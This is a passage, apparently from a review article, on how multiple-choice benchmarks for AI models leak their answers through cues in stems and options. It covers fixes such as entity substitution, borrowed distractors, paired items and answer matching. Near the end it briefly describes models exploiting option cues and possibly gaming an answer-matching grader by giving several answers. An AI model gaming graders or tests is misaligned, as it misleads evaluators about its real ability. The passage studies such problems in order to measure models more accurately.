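The finished questions still give away many of their answers, even to a model that helped screen them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 46.0% of them correctly without the images, although RefineBot accepted only questions that Claude had got wrong. This is probably partly because some questions kept their exam-style wording. Another reason is that a model may fail a question in a few runs and still get it right in the next.

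Seeing the images also made little difference. It raised Claude's score by 3.0 points on the simple conversion and 5.7 on the finished version, and Gemini's by 6.1 and 3.9. Based on these results alone, the rewriting might have made the questions harder without making the images more necessary. Burgess and colleagues argue instead that the models were poor at reading microscope images. Three experts examined 30 of Claude's mistakes and attributed half of them mainly to misreading the image.

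Results from newer models support this explanation. When Asadi and colleagues tested MicroVQA, the images added 17.7 points to GPT-5.1's score and 36.7 points to Gemini 3 Pro's. Better vision couldn't have helped that much if the images were unnecessary. The simple conversion would have hidden most of this progress, because a model that scores 88.4% without the images can gain at most 11.6 points from seeing them.

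### Changing the facts

Rewording a question doesn't help when a model has memorised the fact it asks about. If the evidence is a text, though, the builder can change the fact. *Generating Leakage-Free Benchmarks for Robust RAG Evaluation* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this for tests of *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), in which a system looks up documents before answering. Such a test is a poor measure of how well a system looks things up if the model can already answer without the documents.

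The SeedRG method starts from an existing question and its documents. A language model replaces the names in the question, the answer and the documents with unfamiliar ones of the same type. For example, one original question is about the nationality of the lead singer of the Hurlingham Reggae Band, who is Italian-Scottish. In the new version, the band is Mellow Vibes Harmony and the singer is Galician-Welsh.

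SeedRG then extracts the chain of facts that leads to the answer in both the original and the new version, and discards the new version if the chains differ in structure. It also asks a model the new question three times without the documents. If any reply contains the right answer, SeedRG tries other names.

The table shows the results on 74 questions from HotpotQA.

| Model | Original, no documents | Original, right documents | New version, no documents | New version, right documents |
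|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50.0% | 83.8% | 1.4% | 43.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45.9% | 93.2% | 13.5% | 73.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31.1% | 81.1% | 4.1% | 51.4% |

Without documents, GPT-5 correctly answered half of the original questions but only one of the 74 rewritten ones. Across the three models and the three datasets that Liu and colleagues rewrote, scores without documents ranged from 31% to 82% on the original questions and from 1% to 17% on the rewritten ones.

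Scores also fell when the models were given the right documents, and this fall is harder to interpret. The researchers wanted part of it, because the models could no longer use their memory to make up for poor reading. But the changes may also have damaged some questions, for instance by replacing a name in one place but not another. Claude answered 73% of the questions with the documents, so no more than about 27% can be unanswerable. GPT-5 missed 57%, so damaged questions can explain less than half of its errors.

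The new versions were better at separating RAG systems. The researchers paired GPT-5 with four ways of finding documents. These combinations scored between 83.8% and 86.5% on the original HotpotQA questions, and between 29.7% and 47.3% on the new versions. With only 74 questions, each score has a margin of error of about 8 to 11 points, so the exact order is uncertain. But on another dataset, the researchers repeated the rewriting four times, and the same methods came out best and worst each time.

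Rewriting also worked better than writing new questions from scratch. Liu and colleagues had a model write new questions and documents modelled on the old ones, and told it to use different names and make the documents necessary. GPT-5 still answered 19% to 39% of these questions without the documents. One asked for the nationality of the director of *Pan's Labyrinth*, a famous film. Another was about the lead guitarist of an invented band called The Echoes, but a real band has that name and a different guitarist. A model asked to invent everything tends to use names it has seen before, and the facts it attaches to them may be false.

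This technique suits facts that could easily have been different, such as who sings in a band. It is much harder to use when the evidence is an image. A benchmark builder can't change a lung tumour's grade by editing a report, because the slide will still show the original grade. Zhang and colleagues consider it impractical to edit such enormous images faithfully.

### Hiding the answer from the writer

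Writers who know the right answer tend to give it away. *GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026), which tests AI agents that search a company's records, avoids this by having a model write the question without access to the answer. One question asks whether an employee called Morgan could have known by 5 March that a customer was at risk of leaving, given only the records Morgan was allowed to see.

A program works out the answer from the dates of the records and the rules about who can read them. The language model only turns the case into a natural question. It receives the employee's name, the date, the type of event and a style of phrasing, but not the answer. The program then rejects any wording that contains the answer, the identifier of a record, or a loaded phrase. For example, asking whether a team *neglected* to write a report would suggest that no report exists. If the model repeatedly fails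 these checks, the program uses a fixed, neutral template.

A writer who doesn't know the answer can't slant the question towards it, but the details in the question can still be a clue. If most questions about a certain type of event had the answer "no", an agent could learn to say "no" whenever that type came up. Flynt therefore limits how many questions involve the same person or type of event, and balances "yes" and "no" answers among questions about whether something happened.

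The method is easiest to use when a program can calculate the answer, for example from dates and access rules. The models that rewrote options for CleanSlide and MicroVQA had to be given the correct answer so that they could preserve it. A builder could still withhold the answer from a model that edits only the question text, as long as someone else then checks that the answer fits the new question.

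## Replacing the wrong options

Benchmark builders rewrite the distractors more often than any other part of a question, partly because they are the safest part to change. Anyone who edits the stem or the key has to check again that the evidence supports the answer, while a new distractor only has to be wrong. In the pancake item, a builder could replace the options about the apron and the open window with "Wipes the burnt bits off the pan" and "Pours a thinner layer of batter". A reviewer would then only have to confirm that the cook in the video does neither.

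People are slow at writing good wrong answers, so benchmark builders often have a language model do it. But a model's wrong answers tend to look different from the correct ones.

### Why a model's distractors stand out

A key usually describes something that happened, while a distractor describes something the writer made up. Perez and colleagues built their surgical benchmark, SUREON, from lecture videos in which surgeons talk through an operation. GPT-5 searched the transcripts for moments when the surgeon describes what is on screen, and turned each one into a question and a key. The keys therefore had the detail of a surgeon's account. GPT-5 made up the distractors from general knowledge, and they were shorter and vaguer. Without seeing the videos, a fairly small model, Qwen3-VL-8B, picked the key in 57.7% of the four-option questions.

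A model also tends to use certain words and sentence patterns, and it may be especially good at spotting its own. Ovcharov had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write new distractors for 113 legal questions. Sonnet then found the key without the stem 38.1% of the time, compared with 27.4% for the same questions with their original, human-written distractors. The margins of error overlap, so the difference could be due to chance. Ovcharov still advises builders not to write distractors with a model from a family they plan to test, because the precaution takes almost no effort.

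### Rules for the writer

A builder can even out the options afterwards, as with CleanSlide's shortened ones, or give the writer rules from the start. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *VIRA-Bench*, tested whether models understand short clips of online tutoring. GPT-5 wrote the distractors in a separate step, under three rules:

- The length of every option must be within 20% of the average for that question.
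- Each distractor must refer to a concrete event in the clip.
- All the options must have the same tone and the same amount of hedging.

The length rule limits how much the options can differ in length, but it still allows the key to be the longest option in every question. The options average about 20 words, so a key of 24 words could appear with distractors of 18 or 19.

Wang and colleagues then dropped every question that two models both answered correctly without the clip or its transcript. This removed 10.6% of the questions, although two models guessing independently would both be right on 6.3% of questions that don't give away their answers. On the finished benchmark, two other models scored 29.2% to 29.7% from the question and options alone, which suggests that about 6% of the questions still give away their answers. This good result reflects both the rules and the removal of these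 questions.

In *MS-Exam-Gen*, Basit, Hanif and Shafique (2026) limited the length of the key when generating text questions about the use of MRI scans in multiple sclerosis. In hard questions, the key could be longer than the distractors by at most four words and 15%. In questions that combined several sources, the limits were two words and 8%, and the key could not be the single longest option.

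These questions replaced an earlier batch in which the correct answer was the single longest option 68.1% of the time. In the new batch, it was the longest 6.6% of the time. A simple classifier given only countable features of the options picked the correct answer in 65.7% of the old questions and 36.4% of the new ones.

The cap may have overcorrected, because 6.6% is far below the 25% expected by chance. If every question had one longest option, a test-taker who ruled it out and guessed among the rest would score 31%. The cap also did not address other cues. When the classifier could use the words each option shared with the stem, it found the key in 43.8% of the new questions. Basit and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark is "not cue-free".

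### Borrowing true answers from other questions

A rule can remove only the cues that somebody has thought of. In *Reducing Text Bias in Synthetically Generated MCQAs for VLMs in Autonomous Driving*, Kulgod, Ye and colleagues (2026) found that wrong options can give away nearly every answer through cues that people don't notice.

The researchers, who work at the self-driving car company Zoox, started with 59,940 ten-second clips of traffic seen from above. Each clip had a label describing what one road user does, such as changing lanes, reversing or making a U-turn. In about 19% of the clips, that road user was out of sight, and the label recorded this. Gemini 2.5 Pro turned each label into a question and a correct answer, then wrote three wrong options. The researchers confirmed that the correct answer appeared equally often in all four positions, and they checked a sample of questions for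 obvious giveaways such as length or jargon.

They set aside 1,796 questions for testing. Without the videos, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 38.1% of them correctly, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash 32.7%, and Qwen2-VL-7B 29.6%. After the usual correction for lucky guesses, even Gemini 2.5 Pro's score would mean that only about 17% of the questions give away their answers.

The researchers then trained a very small model, Qwen2-VL-2B, on the other 58,144 questions with their videos and tested it with the videos blanked out. A blank video makes "not visible" a sensible answer, so they split the test questions by whether that option was present. The table also shows results for a second version of the questions with borrowed distractors.

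| Test questions, with the video blanked | Model-written distractors | Borrowed distractors |
|---|---|---|
| "Not visible" is not an option | 91.9% | 27.9% |
| "Not visible" is a wrong option | 64.7% | 0.2% |
| "Not visible" is the key | 99.7% | 100% |

On questions with model-written wrong options and no "not visible" option, the trained model chose the correct answer 91.9% of the time when shown a blank screen instead of the video. Expert labellers who watched the videos averaged 88.7% on a mixed sample of 360 questions. When "not visible" was one of the wrong options, the model still chose the true manoeuvre almost two thirds of the time, even though "not visible" correctly described the blank screen.

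Before training, the same model had scored 23.4% on the questions without a "not visible" option, slightly below chance. As in the stress test by Brown and colleagues, the leak showed up only after a model had learned patterns from other questions in the set. Here, the model learned which wordings go with right answers.

To remove the cues, Kulgod and colleagues stopped writing wrong options. For each question, they picked three other labels at random. For each label, they took a correct answer that Gemini had written for a different clip and changed the name of the road user to match the question. If the car in the clip is turning left, the wrong options might be sentences that correctly described a U-turn, a lane change and a parked car in other clips. Gemini wrote all four options as correct answers, so their style can't reveal which one is right.

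A model trained on the new version scored 27.9% with the videos blanked and no "not visible" option, close to the 25% expected by chance. Some of the excess may arise because some manoeuvres are the right answer more often than others. Reversing is the right answer in 7.9% of the questions and being parked in 6.0%. If the researchers drew the wrong labels evenly, always choosing the most common manoeuvre on offer would score about 27%.

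The change also lowered the trained model's score when it could see the videos, from 93.8% to 75.7%, because it could no longer answer from the text alone. The researchers then also trained the parts of the model that process images, and hid the options from many questions early in training so that the model had to write its own answer. This raised the score to 92.1%. The model could not have scored that high if many of the borrowed options had been right by accident.

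The study covers one small model and one narrow task. Kulgod and colleagues suggest that Gemini may have left unusually strong patterns because its training data included little footage of traffic from above.

### What a score below chance means

On the borrowed version, the untrained Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 38.1% to 20.0%. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 19.9% and Qwen2-VL-7B 21.4%. The margin of error is about two points, so bad luck doesn't explain these scores.

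A score reliably below chance means the text still steers the model, but towards wrong options. Here the "not visible" option may be responsible. If a model without a video never picks it and guesses evenly among the others, it will score about 22%. The untrained Qwen2-VL-2B also tended to avoid "not visible", choosing it in only 12.9% of the questions where it was the correct answer.

A blind score below chance can still help someone guess the answers. If Gemini's choice is right only 20% of the time, someone who rules it out and guesses among the other three options will score 26.7%. That is only slightly better than the 25% expected by chance, but the advantage would grow if the wrong options attracted Gemini more strongly. A builder should therefore aim for a blind score at chance rather than as low as possible. This can be difficult with borrowed answers, which also pushed scores below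 chance in Ovcharov's legal exams.

### When the questions differ too much

Borrowing wrong options from the true answers to other questions suits the driving clips because every question asks what a road user is doing, so the true answer to one is a sensible answer to any other. Surgical questions vary more. SUREON's training set covers 168 kinds of operation, and an answer about a kidney may look out of place in a question about a gallbladder.

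Perez and colleagues tried borrowed answers but chose a different method for their benchmark:

1. Collect the correct answers to all the training questions. For each question, retrieve up to 100 that resemble it in subject, giving priority to answers about the same kind of operation.
2. Show these answers to a language model as examples of style, along with the question, its key and the surgeon's words. Tell the model to write distractors that match the examples in length, vocabulary and detail but are false for this clip.
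3. Do this with three models from different families (MedGemma, Llama and Qwen), each writing six distractors.
4. Draw the final distractors at random from the resulting 18, making sure that they don't all come from one model.

The table shows how often Qwen3-VL-8B chose the correct answer without the videos, before and after training on the text of the questions. The researchers tested it on questions with three wrong options and with six.

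| Distractors | Three, untrained | Three, trained | Six, untrained | Six, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance level | 25.0% | 25.0% | 14.3% | 14.3% |
| Original | 57.7% | 81.8% | not tested | not tested |
| Borrowed answers | 55.6% | 69.9% | 46.3% | 62.3% |
| Llama, no examples | 48.1% | 88.2% | 38.9% | 86.7% |
| Llama, with examples | 40.8% | 90.4% | 29.5% | 88.8% |
| Qwen, with examples | 41.5% | 78.3% | 30.2% | 73.2% |
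| All three models, with examples | 40.1% | 78.9% | 27.7% | 72.5% |

For the untrained model, the full method lowered the blind score from 57.7% to 40.1% with three distractors. With six, the score was 27.7%, but most of that further drop occurs because random guesses are less likely to be right when there are more options. After correction for lucky guesses, about 20% of the questions give away their answers with three distractors and 16% with six.

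The trained model still found most of the keys. Its score of 78.9% with three distractors implies that 72% of the questions leak, only slightly below the 76% for the original distractors. Giving the writer examples of real answers seems to hide the cues that any reader would notice but leave the writer's habits in place. With Llama's distractors, the examples lowered the untrained model's score by seven points and raised the trained model's by two.

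Mixing distractors from the three models was meant to disguise those habits. Perez and colleagues consider the mixture the best option overall, but its advantage over Qwen's distractors alone is at most 2.5 points, and with three distractors the trained model did slightly better on the mixture. Avoiding a model with strong habits, such as Llama, made more difference than mixing.

Borrowed answers show the opposite pattern. The untrained model could usually rule them out, probably because they didn't fit the question. But the trained model learned less from them than from any other kind of distractor, because every option had started out as the correct answer to some question.

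### Redrawing until a trained guesser fails

Because the new distractors left so much for a trained model to exploit, Perez and colleagues next deleted the questions that trained or untrained models could consistently answer without the video. For the test questions, they also trained a stronger guesser on the text of the remaining training questions, going through them ten times. A program then drew six distractors for each test question from the pool of 18 and had the guesser answer five times without the video. If the guesser picked the key fewer than three times, the program kept those distractors. Otherwise it drew again, up to 32 times, and discarded the question if no set worked. About three quarters of the questions remained.

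This procedure could find distractors that happen to fool only one guesser. To check, the researchers compared blind scores before and after the redrawing. The score of a Qwen model trained on their data fell from 36.5% to 21.4%, while that of Gemma 4, which wasn't involved in the process, went from 23.2% to 22.9%. They take Gemma's low score as evidence that the questions are hard for other model families too. But Gemma scored almost as low before the redrawing and wasn't trained on the questions, so its score can't show whether learnable patterns remained. Training a model from another family on the text would be a better test.

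Six surgeons then reviewed 602 of the questions and approved 340, which make up the finished benchmark. Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 52.2% on it with the videos and 31.8% without them, while random guessing scores 14.6%. After the usual correction for guessing, about a fifth of the questions still leak their answers to a strong model. New distractors can't fix all of these because, as Perez and colleagues point out, a question that mentions the stage of an operation can give away its answer whatever the options are.

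The new distractors are also part of the reason the researchers' smaller training set produced a larger gain from video. The table shows their effect separately from the effect of deletion, for one model trained on each version of the set and tested on the finished benchmark.

| Training questions | With video | Without video | Gain from video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original distractors | 22.4% | 13.7% | 8.7 points |
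| New distractors | 39.5% | 22.7% | 16.8 points |
| New distractors, guessable questions deleted | 48.2% | 19.1% | 29.1 points |

Replacing the distractors nearly doubled the gain from seeing the video and kept every question, and deleting questions then added another 12.3 points. Part of the first improvement may come from the model's familiarity with the distractors, because the same three models wrote those in the benchmark and the new ones used in training. The blind score also rose, from 13.7% to 22.7%, which suggests that the model had learned some patterns in how those three models write distractors. With 340 questions, each score has a margin of error of about four to six points.

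### Harder distractors that are still wrong

Even a distractor in exactly the right style gives something away if nobody would believe it. Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Generation of Challenging Multiple-Choice Questions for Vision Language Model Evaluation*, present a program called AutoConverter that writes distractors to match the mistakes people make. It keeps the stem and key of an image question and uses GPT-4o in several roles:

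1. Five proposers each suggest distractors based on one kind of error, such as misreading the image, misunderstanding a concept or reasoning badly.
2. A reviewer comments on how plausible each suggestion is, and the proposers revise them.
3. A selector picks the three hardest.
4. A checker compares the distractors with the key and scores the question from 1 to 5, where 5 means that it is confident there is only one right answer.
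5. If the score is below 4, a refiner changes the distractors and the checker scores them again, for up to three rounds.

One question shows a triangle inside a circle. One side of the triangle is the circle's diameter, the other two are 8 and 15 inches long, and the task is to find the radius. The diameter is 17 inches, so the answer is 8.5. AutoConverter's distractors are 17, from forgetting to halve the diameter; 23, from adding the two sides; and 9.5, from a slip in dividing 17 by 2. A guesser can't easily dismiss any of these as silly.

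The checking steps matter because a distractor can be hard to reject simply because it is correct. On questions from MMMU, four small models averaged 46.0% when GPT-4o wrote the distractors from a one-line prompt, 41.8% with the original human-written ones and 40.7% with AutoConverter's. Without the checker and refiner, the average dropped to 37.8%, but the average correctness score also fell, from 4.69 to 4.28, so some of the extra difficulty probably came from questions with more than one right answer. The models were given the images in all these tests, so the lower scores are evidence that the distractors are harder, but not that they leak less.

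The checker is useful but imperfect. People reviewed 2,400 questions and found that 95% of those with a score of 5 were correct, compared with 84% of those with a 4 and only about half of those with a 1 or 2. A score of 4 is enough to pass, so some faulty questions still pass. When Zhang and colleagues used AutoConverter to build a benchmark of 9,018 questions, annotators reviewed every question that scored below 5. Most of the errors they found were already in the original answers.

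Selecting wrong options by how often a model chooses them makes the risk worse. *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (Guo, Ge and colleagues, 2026) aims to improve the questions used in reinforcement learning, where a model may learn to reach the right answer by elimination. Its method finds the wrong option that the model chooses least often and replaces it with a new one if the model chooses the new one more often. In a check of 200 answers, the share that were right despite faulty reasoning was 26% without this method and 11% with it.

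But a model that can answer the question correctly will also choose a synonym for the answer, so the method tends to favour synonyms. Over seven rounds on 5,000 medical questions, the writer proposed a "wrong" option that meant the same as the correct answer for 222 questions. One pair was thiamine and vitamin B1, which are the same substance. Guo and colleagues used a language model to look for such pairs and replace them.

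A language model that sees only the text can catch synonyms, but it can't tell whether a plausible event happened in the video. Surgeons reviewing SUREON cited ambiguity or a second right answer in 22.5% of the rejections they gave a reason for, and they had to watch the operation to find these problems.

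## The case for changing the question format

Perez and colleagues put a lot of work into their new distractors, but a trained model still found most of the correct answers. Some researchers think results like this suggest that editing items one at a time leaves the underlying problem in place. A model has to see the options to use cues in them, and cues in the stem help it only if the stem goes with one particular answer. A different format can therefore stop a model from using these cues even if nobody has identified them.

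### What a small model learns from the options alone

In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to pick the correct answer from the options without seeing the question. If a benchmark had no training questions, they trained on half of its test questions and tested on the other half. The last column of the table shows scores after the usual correction for lucky guesses.

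| Benchmark | Chance level | Score from options alone | Estimated share that leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, two options | 50% | 83% | 66% |
| MMLU | 25% | 39% | 19% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| HellaSwag | 25% | 87% | 83% |
| GoldenSwag | 25% | 93% | 91% |

MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with extra distractors written by GPT-4 Turbo. Those distractors probably explain much of the difference between the two. HellaSwag asks for the most sensible ending to a short text, and GoldenSwag is a subset of it that other researchers cleaned. Untrained models find fewer correct answers from the options alone in GoldenSwag than in HellaSwag, but the trained model found more. The cleaning removed the easily noticed cues but left the ones that a model can learn.

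The 83% score on TruthfulQA is for the reissued version, which was meant to stop models from exploiting the answer options. Not all of that score comes from clues in the wording, however, because many of the answers are complete statements, and a well-informed model can recognise a true one without seeing the question.

### The same text with opposite answers

One way to defeat text cues is to use the same question and options for two videos with different answers. Suppose a builder films a second cook, who also burns the first pancake but then adds butter instead of turning down the heat. Both items ask the same question and offer the same four options, including turning down the heat and adding butter. The correct answer is turning down the heat for the first video and adding butter for the second.

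A model that ignores the videos receives identical text for both items. If it gives the same answer twice, it gets at most one item right. If it picks at random between the heat and the butter, it gets one right on average, and both right only a quarter of the time. Any cue in the text that points to the heat in one item also points to the heat in the other, so this limit holds even for cues that nobody has noticed.

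The text can still help a little, because a model that rules out the other two options will score 50% instead of 25%. Builders therefore often give credit only when a model gets both items right, so a model that always repeats its answer scores zero.

Yash Goyal and colleagues applied this idea to questions about photographs in 2017 with VQA v2. People wrote the original VQA questions while looking at the photographs, and mostly asked about things that were there. "Yes" was the right answer to 87% of questions beginning "Do you see a". For each question, annotators searched similar photographs for one that would change the answer. A leading model trained on the old questions scored about 60% on the old test and 54% on the new one. But the annotators couldn't always find a suitable photograph, and a model trained on the new questions without any photographs still scored 44%.

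In 2019 Tal Schuster and colleagues built a symmetric test set for FEVER, a dataset in which a model decides whether a sentence from Wikipedia supports or refutes a claim. For example, if a claim and its supporting sentence both give a bridge's opening year as 1932, the builder writes a second claim and a second sentence that both give 1950. Pairing each claim with each sentence makes four items. Each claim and each sentence appears in one supporting pair and one refuting pair, so neither predicts the label on its own. BERT's accuracy was about 86% on ordinary FEVER items and 58% on the symmetric set, where guessing scores 50%.

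Two projects in 2020 created pairs of test items by editing existing ones. Matt Gardner and colleagues had experts make small changes to items from ten datasets, usually so that the right answer changed. Models scored up to 25% lower on these *contrast sets* than on the original items. Divyansh Kaushik and colleagues had crowd workers make *counterfactual edits*, turning positive film reviews into negative ones and the reverse with as few changes as possible. A simple classifier trained on the original reviews scored 80% on other unedited reviews and 51% on the edited ones.

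NaturalBench (2024) pairs the questions as well as the images. Each group has two photographs and two questions, and the answer to each question differs between the photographs. A model gets full credit only if it answers all four combinations correctly. Random guessing on yes-or-no questions would achieve this in one of every 16 groups on average. GPT-4o got full credit in about 40% of the groups, compared with over 90% for people.

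### Finding the second set of evidence

The main difficulty with pairs is that every question needs two sets of evidence with different answers. NaturalBench made these easier to find by looking for pairs of photographs whose captions an image-matching model confused. ChatGPT then wrote questions that distinguished the photographs, and people checked the results. This works for ordinary photographs because they are plentiful, but someone building a benchmark from 300 surgical videos may not find two that fit the same question with different answers.

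Zhang and colleagues, who built CleanSlide, made such pairs from slides of different patients. One of their questions asks whether an invasive breast cancer contains necrosis, or dead tissue. One patient's pathology report records it as present and the other's as absent. Both slides show the same type of cancer and come from the same hospital or other source, because a model might otherwise tell them apart by how the laboratory stained them. Using identical text doesn't remove such cues from the slides. If most slides with necrosis came from one laboratory, a model could often answer correctly by recognising that laboratory's staining.

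Since a slide doesn't always show what the report describes, even a perfect reader wouldn't change its answer on every pair. Zhang and colleagues therefore also count how often a model's change matches the reports when it does change its answer. A model that reacts only to irrelevant differences between the slides will be right about half the time.

### Pairs that share their options

A pair can instead keep the options fixed and change the question. This protects against cues in the options and also works for benchmarks without images or passages. Writing such pairs by hand takes a lot of work, so *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?* (Balepur and Rudinger, 2024) extracts them from existing questions.

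The new set was built from 7,611 common-sense questions in six datasets. Two questions were linked if the key to each closely matched a distractor of the other. For example, one question asks what some aerosols can block to lower temperatures, with "the sun" as the key and "rainfall" among the distractors. Another asks what increases moisture, with "rain" as the key and "the sun" among the distractors. In the new set, both questions offer only "the sun" and "rain". A model that looks only at the options can't do better than chance on the pair. Each wrong answer is also plausible, because a benchmark builder had already used it as a distractor for that question.

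The method produced 820 questions, about 11% of the original collection, so it discards even more than strict pruning does. The new questions have two options each, compared with up to eight in the original datasets.

Balepur and Rudinger then tested 12 language models and found that they ranked in nearly the same order on the paired questions as on the original ones. Kendall's tau, which measures how well two rankings agree, was 0.88 or 0.91, depending on how many worked examples the prompt contained, so only about three or four of the 66 pairs of models changed order. The models that ranked highest on the original questions also tended to do best from the options alone, which might suggest that they owed their rank to shortcuts, but in that case they should have fallen in the ranking on the paired questions.

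The result is good evidence that none of the 12 models relied on the options much more than the others. It is weaker evidence about whether the scores are too high, because a shortcut that helps every model equally leaves the ranking unchanged. The models also answered without reasoning first, and newer models that reason at length use the options more.

### Free answers checked against a reference

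Chandak and colleagues would rather remove the options. One MMLU-Pro question asks for the total change in entropy when nitrogen gas doubles its volume. Nine of the ten options are in joules per kelvin, such as "2.3 J/K", while the key is "0". A model can pick it as the odd one out without knowing any physics. Someone could add the missing unit, but having the model write its own answer removes the cue even if nobody has noticed it.

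Written answers are difficult to grade because a correct answer can be worded in many ways. In *answer matching*, a second model checks whether the written answer means the same thing as the reference answer. This model doesn't need to be able to solve the problem. Without a reference, judging an answer can be as hard as answering the question.

Chandak and colleagues tested several scoring methods on hard problems from MATH, a set of competition maths problems. They had Qwen2.5-7B answer the problems, and a rule-based program determined which of its free answers were correct. They then measured how well each method agreed with the program, using *Scott's pi*:

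π = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the share of problems on which the two agree, and Pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often they mark answers correct. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance.

| Scoring method | Scott's pi |
|---|---|
| Answer matching by DeepSeek V3 | 0.98 |
| Answer matching by Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek V3 judging without a reference | 0.72 |
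| Model judges each option separately as true or false | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |

Lucky guesses can't explain the figure for multiple choice. The model solved about 52% of the problems without options. If it had guessed among four options on the rest, it would have scored 64%, and pi would have been about 0.75.

The comparison is a little unfair to multiple choice, though. Answer matching grades the same written answer as the program does, while multiple choice has the model answer again by choosing from a list of options. The 0.97 shows that the matcher grades accurately, and the 0.26 shows that choosing an answer is a poor substitute for producing one. That second result matters only if the benchmark should measure how well a model produces answers.

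A program can't reliably grade answers written in ordinary language, so two of the researchers graded free-form answers to 493 MMLU-Pro questions and 126 from GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The best matchers agreed with a human grader about as well as the two humans agreed with each other. Multiple-choice scores agreed much less with the human grades.

Switching formats also changed which models ranked highest, and scores on GPQA-Diamond fell by more than 20 points. The new format cost about the same or less to run, even with the extra model, because models give longer responses to multiple-choice questions. When a model's own answer isn't among the options, it often starts over or goes through them one by one.

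### How much the options help

In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) ran the reverse experiment by adding options to questions that had none. They used SimpleQA, which asks for short facts such as names and dates. They kept each correct answer and added five distractors, which GPT-4.1 wrote with human help. If a model scores 40% on the open version, random guessing on the questions it missed should raise its score to 50% on the six-option version. The models they tested consistently gained much more than guessing would add.

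One question asks for the date on which South Dakota legislators introduced a resolution against Governor Kristi Noem. Qwen2.5-72B wrongly answered 18 February 2021 without options, but correctly chose 24 February 2022 when given them. Five of the six options are in February, five are in 2022, and two fall on the 24th, but only the correct option has all three features. The polio question from the medical teachers' guide has the same convergence cue.

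But the extra points on multiple-choice questions aren't all due to cues. Someone who can't recall a name may still recognise it in a list, and an open question gives no credit for that knowledge.

Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, compared multiple-choice and free-answer formats for 27 models on 15 benchmarks. Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher when they saw the options before reasoning. Nearly every model gained more than lucky guesses would explain. Reasoning models picked the option nearest to a wrong calculation in only about 23% of the cases in which they were right with the options and wrong without them, so this wasn't the main reason for the gain either. Some of the gap may come from strict grading, since a program marked the free answers and penalised numbers with too many digits.

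They also tried a compromise, in which a model works out its answer before it sees the options. Multiple-choice scores still predicted performance on open questions well, as long as the model did no further reasoning after seeing the options. This format is easy to grade, but it works poorly for models that always reason before they reply, because they start reasoning again once they see the options. Harder distractors weren't a dependable alternative. Most models gained less from the options alone in MMLU-Pro than in MMLU, but reasoning models still gained more from MMLU-Pro's options than other models did from MMLU's.

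A model's wrong choice is also often a misleading guide to its actual mistake, according to a later version of *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters*. This is a problem for programs such as AutoConverter, which write each distractor to represent a particular kind of error.

The format matters for training too. Liu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-VL-7B on questions about images, then tested it on multiple-choice and open versions of four benchmarks. Training on multiple-choice questions raised its average multiple-choice score from 43.7% to 47.8% but lowered its open score from 28.5% to 24.7%. Training on open versions raised both scores, to 46.8% on multiple-choice questions and 34.0% on open ones.

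### Which questions survive without options

Many multiple-choice questions don't work without their options. Some refer to the options directly, such as "Which of the following is true?", and others have several good answers, of which the builder listed only one. Liu and colleagues estimated that 48.9% of a sample from MMLU-Pro and 44.1% of MMMU's validation questions could have their options removed without further changes. Chandak and colleagues had to drop more than half of their questions. Law, psychology and history lost the most, because questions with numerical answers are more likely to have a single correct answer. Changing the format can therefore narrow a benchmark's coverage, just as deleting questions does.

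To keep more of the questions, Liu and colleagues had a language model rewrite them in one of four ways:

- A question with a numerical answer specifies the units and the format.
- A question with a short answer, such as a car maker, comes with a list of acceptable names.
- A question that needs a phrase or sentence as its answer becomes a short open question.
- A question that depends on its options becomes a list of statements for the model to mark true or false.

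A program can grade all of these formats except the open questions, so a model has to grade only 4% to 28% of the items, depending on the benchmark. The true-or-false lists are less of a change than they seem, because the model still sees all the statements together and can look for the odd one out. They are also harder for a reason unrelated to leaks, since the model must mark every statement correctly. In 72% of the lists GPT-5 got wrong, it had marked more than one statement true.

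GPT-5's score on MMMU fell from 79.2% to 59.5% after the rewriting. If it had guessed among four options on the questions it couldn't answer, it would have scored about 70% on the multiple-choice version, so lucky guesses could account for roughly half of the fall. The rest could come from cues, recognition, harder formats or faulty rewrites.

### Graders make mistakes, and stems still leak

Liu and colleagues checked the grading of 600 responses. A language model alone graded 97.3% of them correctly, and rules combined with a model graded 98.5% correctly. Errors of this size matter little when one model leads another by ten points, but they could reverse the order of two models a point apart.

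Models may also learn to exploit the grader. Chandak and colleagues told their matcher to accept a response with extra answers, as long as it covers everything in the reference. A model choosing between two dates could try giving both. They didn't test how well the matcher resists such gaming, but they suggest also reporting multiple-choice scores, so that readers will be suspicious of a model that does well only with the matcher.

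Removing the options also does not fix a leak in the stem. A model that reads about a burnt pancake can suggest turning down the heat whether or not that is one of the options. Always answering "2" works on the counting questions in VSI-Bench, which never had options.

A rewrite can even make the stem give away more. One MMMU item shows a work by Goya and asks what the painter was doing at the time. The options include political exile in England, serving as a soldier and working as court painter to the king of Spain. Liu and colleagues' open version asks what "professional position" Goya held when he made the work. Goya is well known as a court painter, and the new stem reveals that the answer is a job, so anyone who knows a little about him can answer without the picture. The original distractors at least offered other possibilities.

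### Replacing an option with "none of the above"

A builder without the resources for pairs or a grader can keep the multiple-choice format and sometimes remove the correct option. *WiCkeD* (Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe, 2025) removes one option at random from each question and adds "None of the above". With four options, the correct one is removed a quarter of the time, which makes "None of the above" the correct answer. Always choosing it scores 25%, so the chance level stays the same.

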